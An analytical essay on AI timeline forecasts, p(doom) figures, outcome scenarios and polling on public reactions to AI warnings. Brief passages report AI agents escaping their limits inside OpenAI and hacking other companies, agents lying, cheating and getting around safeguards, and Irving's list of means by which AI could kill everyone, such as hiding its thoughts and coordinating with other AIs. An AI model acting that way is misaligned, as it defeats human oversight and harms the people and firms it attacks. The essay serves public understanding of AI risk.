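Lifland and colleagues titled their latest update, published on 10 November, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the improvement of AI. In the text, they forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would "likely" arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. They defined this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that a higher milestone, AI that can automate all white-collar work, would arrive before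 2028.

The title is stronger than any of these statements. It leaves out the assumption that nobody intervenes, and "will happen" suggests more confidence than "likely", even with "looks like" in front. A reader could also assume that the title's 2027 applies to the higher milestone. One of their methods, which extrapolated from how much AI company staff say AI speeds up their work, gave mid-2028 rather than 2027. By the next morning the post had a plainer subtitle, "Our timelines have shortened", but kept the same title.

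凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", 2026), a Chinese news report, described METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress in unusual detail. The central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR introduced its figure for AI's share of the acceleration with "We guess".

The report's headline was also careful, saying that a super AI researcher *may* come next year. But a summary supplied with the article said that the forecast had moved earlier by five months. Five months was actually how far AI's contribution to research was now ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved by about a year or more, since in August he had given a superhuman AI researcher only even odds of arriving before 2029.

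Other readers substituted a different milestone. Croxton's headline, nine days after the update, referred to "superintelligent AI". Lifland uses "superintelligence" for a higher standard, AI whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median one. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, quoted the 35–65% range correctly but summarized it in the next sentence as "they predict superintelligence in 2027". His main objection does not depend on that summary. METR's evidence was about AI research, and people with long timelines mostly doubt that automating AI research would quickly produce AI that can do everything else.

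Following one milestone through all the announcements gives a calmer picture. These are Kokotajlo's medians for AI that matches top human experts, except in the last row, which gives the range for all the authors:

| Date | Forecast | Title or headline |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | "AI 2027" |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | "Leading AI expert delays timeline…" |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | "Q1 2026 Timelines Update" |
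| August 2026 | November 2028 | "Uplift and Revenue" |
| November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" |

In August 2026, his median forecast was within months of what it had been when the story came out. Someone who saw only the January headline would have thought he was backing down.

### Was the title a mistake?

One forum commenter called it slightly disingenuous to name a scenario after the most likely year when the authors' medians were later. Like Ord, the commenter worried about how the public would react if 2027 passed uneventfully, and suggested a year between 2028 and 2030 to keep the story relevant for longer. Lifland answered that using the most likely year is fair if it is not too far out in the distribution and the authors are open about it. Another commenter argued that people who see a serious risk of something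 happening soon should say so, even if they think it less than 50% likely.

The defence of setting the scenario in 2027 is reasonable. A story has to be set in some year, and the events of November have made 2027 look less far-fetched than it did in January. But Lifland's second condition was openness, and AI 2027 did not meet it well when most of its readers first found it. In the month it was published, a sympathetic reviewer predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast, and wished that the warning about this had been more visible than a footnote.

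The model behind the date drew heavier criticism. The blogger titotal examined a version in which the length of task AI can complete doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time. The doublings take 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The curve therefore reaches infinity by then, whatever task length it starts from. titotal reported that someone had cut the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and still got a most likely date in 2026. Because the forecast hardly depends on what AI can do today, the model is a poor way to learn from current AI.

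Lifland agreed with some of these points and changed the model, though he thought titotal was too dismissive of this kind of work. In July 2025 he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections. He argued in the longer defence, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, that people can't avoid making decisions that depend on timelines. For example, someone deciding whether to go to law school has to guess, at least implicitly, whether AGI will arrive before the degree pays off.

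He is right that people have to guess, but an elaborate model can make a guess look better supported than it is. By August 2026 the team itself thought that forecasting from task lengths had "huge weaknesses", including its sensitivity to how fast the doublings speed up, which was close to titotal's complaint. The team's judgement about the general direction seems to have held up better than its equations. The November forecast doesn't vindicate the original model, because it rests mainly on evidence about Anthropic that nobody had in April 2025.

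### Checks for scenario writers

Put the probability next to the title. The authors of *AI 2027* could have opened with something like this:

> In this story, AI overtakes the best human experts in 2027. We think that is the most likely year, but we put the odds of it happening by then at less than even. Daniel Kokotajlo's median is 2028 and Eli Lifland's is 2031.

A writer can help keep a scenario from reading as a prediction by publishing a second one that differs on the point readers are most likely to misunderstand. Lifland told AXRP that *AI 2027* has two endings partly because a single one might have made the team look too confident. But AI overtakes humans in 2027 in both, so the endings show uncertainty only about survival, not timing. A companion story in which progress stalls until the late 2030s would have helped more. The group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, partly describes what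 the group thinks governments should do. A writer should say whether a story is a forecast or a recommendation.

Naming the milestone every time, and pointing out when it changes, helps readers see how much a forecast has moved. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. That winter, his median for an Automated Coder was early 2032. Because the second milestone is easier to reach, his timeline had lengthened by more than the roughly two years between those dates.

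It helps to keep a dated log of revisions and leave the old figures in place. AI Futures Project has a good one that goes back to 2018, links to the original statements and gives reasons for most of the changes. In places, Lifland admits that he has forgotten why he changed his mind. The log would have been more useful if it had been published alongside the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025.

When a newspaper misreports a revised forecast, the forecaster can write to the reporter and the editor by name and give them a sentence to print. For the stories of January 2026, that sentence could have been "Kokotajlo's median for AGI has moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and his most likely year has moved from 2027 to 2028 or 2029."

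## Describing good and catastrophic outcomes and their probabilities

AI overtakes people in the same year in both endings of *AI 2027*, but humanity survives in only one. A forecaster who has estimated when transformative AI will arrive still has to say how well it will go.

### When it comes and how well it goes

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, estimates separately how soon superintelligence might arrive and whether people could control it. In the podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down. He also thought that no single current method had a better than even chance of letting people control it. Developers can combine methods, and Christiano hopes that AI will find a better one along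 the way, so it would be a mistake to multiply the two figures into a one-in-six chance of disaster.

People often give a single figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe, and that figure combines both answers. Two invented forecasters show what it can hide:

| Forecaster | Superintelligence by 2040 | Catastrophe if it arrives | Catastrophe by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Ben | 18% | 50% | 9% |

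Ana expects an enormous change that will probably go well, and she wants schools and tax systems to be ready for it. Ben doubts that superintelligence will come by 2040 but thinks it would have about an even chance of ending in disaster, so he mostly wants to stop anyone from building it too soon. A reporter who asked each of them only for the chance of catastrophe would conclude that they agreed.

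The date can still affect the outcome. Suppose a third forecaster thinks superintelligence is certain to come, with a 30% chance of catastrophe if it arrives before 2030 and 10% if it arrives later. If she gives the early date a 40% chance, her overall figure is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%. If news then leads her to raise the chance of an early date to 60%, her overall figure rises to 22%, although she has learned nothing new about safety.

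AI researchers disagree about whether slower progress would be better for humanity. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one.

### Optimists who fear the worst

The same survey shows how many researchers take both extremes seriously. Respondents had to assume that machines would someday be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

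Most respondents (68.3%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48.4% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 58.6% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Overall, 64% put some probability on both extremes.

About a third of all respondents (68.3% × 48.4%) thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one but still saw a real chance of disaster. Calling them either "optimists" or "doomers" would hide part of their view.

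The LEAP panel's forecasts from spring 2026 separate the size of AI's effect from whether it is good. Panellists used a ten-point scale of importance devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the experts' average probabilities for AI's impact by 2040:

| Impact comparable to | Level | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The rise of humans | 10 | 11% |
| Agriculture | 9 | 24% |
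| Electricity | 8 | 35% |
| Anything smaller | 7 or below | 30% |

The last row is the probability left over from the other three. The experts gave a 35% chance to something like electricity and the same chance to something bigger. Superforecasters gave almost identical answers.

These answers don't show whether respondents expected the change to be welcome. When asked separately about AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public predicted a somewhat or very positive one. The other 58% of the public did not necessarily expect harm, since some may have expected little effect or a balance of good and bad.

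In their more specific answers, the experts predicted both benefits and harms. Of these experts, 72.7% expected AI to make people better at solving problems, and 68.4% expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. If the same experts answered both questions, at least 41% must have expected both. Headlines rarely describe such a future, which would be neither a utopia nor a catastrophe.

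### Abundance

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes what might happen "if everything goes right". He believes most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad the risks are. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), he predicts that this AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

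Amodei's argument for this tenfold speed-up starts from a few breakthroughs, such as gene editing and genome sequencing. He estimates that biologists make about one such discovery a year and that together these drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make them, which suggests that talent is the scarce resource. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei argues that with many more brilliant researchers, such discoveries could come ten times as fast.

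He also lists what would slow this down. Cells grow only so fast, some data does not exist yet, and clinical trials take years. Accounting for these limits makes his prediction more believable than a promise of instant cures, but the tenfold figure is still his guess. Nobody has tested what happens when a field gains millions of first-rate scientists, and his examples are discoveries we already know were possible.

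### Catastrophe

The best-known statement of the opposite view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI did not care about people and used the world's resources for its own ends, we would tend to die as a side effect, even if it did not hate us. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* calls the book "unequivocal" that the current path will almost certainly end our species. The book's title describes what happens if someone builds superintelligence, but gives no date.

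Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, is much less certain. In his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (3 October 2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and adds, "I'm not claiming precision." He chose the figure to show that people have not settled the most basic arguments about AI safety, and he doubts they will before it is too late to change course. He thinks AI could kill us all using its skill at hacking, persuading people, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other AIs. He wants companies to pause development now.

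Irving also expects great benefits if people succeed in aligning superintelligence. In a June interview with Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he said he expected an end to ageing, software with almost no bugs, and the option of uploading human minds to machines. People who chose not to upload would be "essentially irrelevant to the economy", but he hoped they would find meaning in family and exploration. Separately, he said he expected superintelligence in two to three years, though it could take 10 to 20.

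Irving and Amodei disagree about whether a model trained to behave well will keep doing so as AI advances, and the answer largely determines which of their two futures would happen. Irving recalls that when they argued about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019, Amodei thought the good behaviour would carry over if developers made the model bigger. Irving expects a sharp change when AI passes human level, and all the evidence so far comes from below that point.

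Irving gives an example from DeepMind's Sparrow project. The team had trained a model to answer factual questions without being racist, and then taught it to write poetry. It still answered questions politely, but it would readily write racist poems. This shows that good behaviour can fail to carry over to a new task. It is much weaker evidence about whether good behaviour would fail to carry over in a superintelligent system, which Irving treats as an open question.

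### Normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a different view in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. According to Aalborg University's summary, the essay describes AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, with effects that unfold over decades and that existing institutions can control.

"Normal" is easily misread as "unimportant". As Prospect points out, people divide history into before and after electricity and the internet. On LEAP's scale, an AI as important as electricity is at level 8, which the experts consider the most likely level. Many of the people who expect a great deal from AI therefore expect something that Narayanan and Kapoor would call normal. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who had come round to their view because OpenAI's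 GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood it. Their argument is about how societies absorb a technology, so the quality of a single product is not evidence for or against it.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens sums up the policy advice as reducing uncertainty and building resilience. Drastic steps to control superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be normal. The blogger thinks this advice may be right but objects, in the LessWrong version, that AI's effects can be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because two decades of slow adoption would look much the same whether or not something stranger came afterwards.

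Supporters of all three positions have evidence, but their conclusions go well beyond it. The strongest recent evidence for the catastrophic view comes from summer 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI and later hacked other companies.

| Position | Documented | Asserted |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | AI has helped with major discoveries, including Nobel-winning work on proteins | Far more capable AI would speed up biology tenfold, and people would share the benefits |
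| Catastrophe | AI agents have escaped their limits and attacked other companies' systems | A far more capable AI would get out of control and kill everyone |
| Normal technology | Electricity took decades to raise productivity, and most firms report no effect of AI on jobs yet | More capable AI will spread just as slowly, and existing institutions will cope |

### How speakers end up in camps

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that the chance of human extinction within ten years was over 10% and that his company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people treated this either as a terrible blunder or as fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to go public. People could react in either way without considering whether 10% is about right.

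People are similarly suspicious of hopeful statements. Amodei writes that AI companies praising their technology can sound like propagandists, which is one reason Anthropic talks more about risks. But this emphasis leads people to conclude that he is a "doomer". So a company head can expect some listeners to hear any description of the future as advertising.

Some critics reject the whole subject on these grounds. Ball's article *We're all going to die, but not from AI* presents the danger of extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. Company heads do tell such stories, and some of them gain from the attention. But the industry did not invent all of the concern. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who has no AI company to promote, used to worry more about climate change. He wrote in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) that he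 didn't know how worried to be, and that his earlier reasons for dismissing the danger were the kind that make informed people roll their eyes. He asks readers who dismiss it to learn the usual replies to their arguments and answer them.

Another complaint is that warnings don't tell people what they can do. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wrote that such posts leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Whether a warning suggests a course of action is a good test of it. Irving's essay passes, at least for governments, because he calls for a pause.

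Outcomes in the middle get less attention partly because they are harder to put in a sentence. "Everyone dies" needs no explanation, while a future in which medicine improves and a few firms grow extremely powerful has winners and losers, and a writer has to say who they are. Yet AI researchers worry about such futures a great deal. In the 2023 survey, the share who thought each of these deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years was:

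- false information, such as deepfakes: 86%;
- manipulation of public opinion on a large scale: 79%;
- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses: 73%;
- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people: 73%;
- worse economic inequality: 71%.

Most of these could happen in a world that also cured cancer.

### What people mean by p(doom)

A person's p(doom) is their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. That definition is loose, which explains part of the spread in the figures below. Axios reported the individual estimates, except Irving's, in its article on Hubinger and in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026). The tournament is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds.

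| Source | Outcome | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | "p(doom)" | Not stated | 99.99% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Everyone dies | Not stated | About 50% |
| Dario Amodei | Catastrophe | Not stated | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | Extinction | Not stated | 10–20% |
| Evan Hubinger | Extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| ESPAI 2023, median | Extinction or similar loss of power | Within 100 years | 5% |
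| Tournament's AI experts, median | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament's superforecasters, median | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |

Hubinger's figure covers one decade, so if he sees any danger after that, his figure for all time must be higher. Amodei's "catastrophe" may include events that most people would survive. Hinton has said that anybody who gives such a probability, himself included, is "really just making a wild guess".

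### The case against using p(doom) in policy

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the fullest argument that governments should ignore these figures. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a government that restricts people's freedom must give them reasons, including those who disagree. If it relies on a probability, it has to explain where the probability came from. They know of three ways to do this, and they think all three fail for extinction by AI.

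One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases, as insurers do with drivers. For a rare political event, such as a country leaving the eurozone, forecasters can look at failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but we can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low estimate, but only of the risk from today's AI.

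Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have recorded thousands of small impacts, from which they can work out how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests also helps them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. With AI, the unknowns are future inventions and how governments behave, and nobody has a reliable theory of either.

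The remaining basis for these probabilities is personal judgement. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero for the bar to be visible on the chart. Narayanan and Kapoor say these two figures differ by a factor of at least 100. They also read the forecasters' reasons and concluded that the forecasters were speculating much as anyone else would. Some imagined AI cooling the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and others thought it might leave us alone and look for resources in space.

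Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that governments cannot simply trust whichever forecaster has the best record. Two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1% and so exaggerates every danger rarer than that. Their forecasts differ on only about one question in a hundred, and their average Brier scores differ by roughly 0.0000003. Luck affects the scores far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to identify the better forecaster with confidence.

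The figure of a trillion assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both in much the same way, and a similar calculation gives roughly 80,000. If all the questions were about events with less than a 1% chance, about 800 might be enough. So it is possible to test whether someone exaggerates rare dangers in general. But a good record on rare floods or bank failures would be weak evidence that their AI forecasts are accurate, so this part of the argument still holds, though less strongly.

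Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published figures are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. In some circles, a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher number. They say there are also reasons the figures might be too low, but leave those out because they think the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions.

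Their last worry is about multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous loss. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which could justify almost any policy. Gowers similarly calculates that mathematicians who reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save eight million lives on average. But he uses the calculation to defend a research institute, which restricts nobody's freedom. A government that used the same calculation to ban a technology would need much firmer evidence.

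Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk, and should instead choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Aryeh Englander replied in a reader comment on AI Snake Oil that uncertainty "cuts both ways", since if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. He also asked why policies should have to work if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. The claim that restrictions would probably raise the risk is the weakest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because it relies on the kind of judgement that they tell governments not to trust in the rest of the essay.

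Another reader raised a problem for both sides. The chance that an asteroid wipes us out is low partly because we would try to deflect it, so the low chance is no reason not to try. Scientists can calculate the asteroid risk as if nobody did anything, but AI risk has no such baseline, because people create the danger and companies work on controlling AI anyway to make it a better product. A p(doom) is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster says what she assumes governments and companies will do.

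In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also advised anyone who used the tournament's figures at all to prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. Todd found that superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress more than AI experts have. This removes a reason for assuming that the superforecasters' 0.38% is better than the experts' 3%, though it doesn't show that 3% is better.

### Did the wording produce the 5%?

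When Grace and colleagues published their 2023 survey, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers who had been invited to take it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took extinction as their starting point. Tim van Erven took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would kill everyone. Critics also pointed out that the survey's funders included groups concerned about extinction.

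AI Impacts has a good answer to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to respond. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. About 95% of people who started the survey finished it, so few could have quit in protest. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before they saw any mention of extinction.

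This does not fully answer Dietterich, because worried and unworried respondents read the same questions about extinction. And if people who can hardly remember thinking about the subject give the same median as everyone else, 5% may just be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

Two of the survey's results support that doubt. Some respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median was 5%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. As with the analysts in Istanbul, naming a cause seems to have made the event more believable.

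In a separate study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates read about unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that nobody seems to have replicated the finding. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject also give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. These are decent reasons not to reduce every answer by a factor of a million, but 5% is still not a measurement of the risk.

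AI Impacts admits that nobody knows how much of the median 5% estimate refers to literal extinction, since the questions included other permanent disasters and some respondents said they had those in mind. The survey does disprove the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried. An accurate headline would be "Half of AI researchers surveyed see at least a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or a similar disaster".

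### Evidence that would count in court

Cotra fears extinction from AI and strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how likely it is, but she has more sympathy for their essay than most people who share her fears do. She compares science to a court. A juror may learn something true from a rumour or a defendant's shifty manner, but judges exclude such evidence because a system that allowed it would be easy to abuse. Scientists similarly ignore some good arguments so that people who start from different assumptions can still agree on what is left.

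By this standard, the argument that superintelligence will kill everyone is speculative, but Cotra doesn't think that makes it wrong. Several once-speculative claims are now facts. People used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision, and companies have since done all three. Researchers also have thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. She thinks scientists could agree on enough of this to justify serious technical standards in time. She considers the alternative deadly, and one reader asked her how likely such agreement was.

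Her comparison can be taken further, because courts use different standards of proof for different decisions. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a civil claim usually has to be only more likely than not, and police can get a search warrant with less. Governments could likewise decide that existing evidence is enough to require companies to report dangerous incidents, but ask for much more before banning a whole line of research.

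Some researchers who doubted that probabilities are useful for policy have tried to avoid them altogether. In another article for Scientific American, they describe testing whether AI could cause extinction at all. Their work may help governments find weaknesses to fix, but a government that learns extinction is possible still has to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

### The number behind "negligible"

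Suppose a safety rule would cost 1 unit and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 units. The rule would save, on average, 500 units times the original chance of catastrophe, so it is worth its cost if that chance is above 0.2%. A minister who rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than that, even if she has never named a figure.

She may have other reasons, such as doubting that the rule would work or believing, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that a government should not restrict people on the basis of such a calculation. Other people can argue with her reason if she states it, but if she says only that the risk is "negligible", they can't tell whether she means 1% or one in a billion.

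Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. In an essay against using such figures, Narayanan and Kapoor cite this to show that the figures mean different things to different people. But they also rely on a figure to explain their own view, saying that 15% is about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%.

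In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) argues that giving numbers also lets people show how they would change their minds. Hickman, who works for Metaculus, imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million. The sceptic sees a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. That is a thousandfold increase, not the tenfold one Hickman describes. The figures also contradict each other, because a 1% chance of the attack times a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it is one in 100,000, already ten times the sceptic's total. The contradiction supports Hickman's case for numbers, since nobody could have found it if the sceptic had just said "very unlikely".

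Numerical forecasts proved useful before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Commentators wrote that an attack was unlikely, and President Biden called one a "distinct possibility", while the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. But those forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border, and they knew within weeks who was right. People estimating p(doom) have neither advantage. Their estimates help them say what they believe and find out where they disagree, but are poor evidence about the risk itself.

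### Describing the whole range

A writer with room for one paragraph can describe several outcomes, say what each depends on, and make clear which figures are guesses. If an editor wants a single p(doom), printing a high estimate and a low one together, with their sources, is better.

Nobody can calculate how AI will turn out. If it outperforms human experts and people can control it, it may bring cures decades sooner than we would find them ourselves. Who benefits will depend on who owns the AI and how governments share the gains. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, it could still change most people's work, but over decades. How well that goes will depend on how governments deal with problems such as fraud, surveillance and lost jobs. If companies build AI that they cannot control, it could permanently take power from people or kill everyone. The risk depends on whether the good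 behaviour of today's systems carries over to far more capable ones, and on whether companies wait to build those until they know. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records on other subjects gave a median 0.38% chance of human extinction by 2100. Both figures are based on personal judgement, not on past cases or a tested theory.

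## Measuring what deadlines, hopes and warnings do to public opinion

People already have expectations about AI's future before they read a message about it. To measure the message's effect, a researcher needs to know readers' earlier views, or the views of similar people who never read it.

### What people already expect

The most detailed answers about timing come from Sweden. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take a survey in 2024, and 1,026 of them did. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six developments, and those who said yes then chose a period:

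| Development | Will happen | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 83% | 57% |
| Very large rise in unemployment | 41% | 28% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 40% | 20% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 39% | 28% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 34% | 10% |
| Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as humans | 28% | 13% |

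When Fors Connolly and colleagues surveyed the Swedish public, 72% of respondents said AI would never be able to do every job, and only 5% said it would take more than 20 years. Among those who did expect it, the median answer was 11 to 15 years. These figures don't support the claim Fors Connolly and colleagues make in their summary, that people expected AGI more than 20 years from now. A single date for the Swedish public would leave out the majority who said never.

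More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI that could do every job, which is also odd. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that the phrase "all types of jobs" made people more sceptical, as the word "occupations" seems to have done with AI researchers.

Americans gave much earlier dates in the survey behind *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024). In 2023, the median respondent expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. Specialists often use "AGI" and "human-level AI" interchangeably, so many respondents were probably guessing at what the terms meant. The medians also exclude people who answered "already" or "never" instead of giving a number.

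### How many people fear extinction?

Polls about extinction vary even more. In October 2025, 53% of American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). When The Argument, a magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought extinction by AI was likely (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). In September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

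The pollsters asked different people different questions, so the results don't show that fear halved over the winter and then nearly tripled. "Concerned" is especially hard to interpret, because one person can be concerned about a 1% chance of extinction, while another may be saying only that extinction would be terrible. Quinnipiac also asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival. Even someone who thinks this very unlikely can agree with that. When YouGov asked in March 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned.

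None of these questions asked for a probability, so no one can compare the answers with an expert's p(doom).

### Does a nearer deadline worry people more?

Many people who warn about AI assume that the public will take it more seriously if the predicted date is close. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in an experiment published in *The Journal of Politics* and summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI and robotics to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineering to nursing. One group read that this would happen by 2026, another by 2030 and the third by 2060. The fourth group read nothing about dates.

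Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, said how worried they were, and rated policies such as a universal basic income, job retraining and limits on automation. Nearer dates generally did not make people more worried or more supportive of any policy. Menon and Zhang also combined the three groups that had read a warning and found them more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of the policies.

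Taken separately, only the 2060 warning significantly raised worry about losing a job. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the later date more believable. But this result does not show that "2060" worked better than "2026", since two similar effects can fall on either side of the significance threshold. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two groups. A smaller difference could easily be missed.

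UC Merced's own news story, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), says near the top that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but further down it says that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry. A journalist who read only the first few paragraphs could have reported the opposite of the main finding.

Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test whether people believed the forecasts. Someone who read in March 2024 that AI could replace nurses by 2026 may simply not have believed it. So the experiment shows that stating a near date does little by itself, but not how people would react if they believed it.

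### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics say that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes, and that this suits the companies responsible. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

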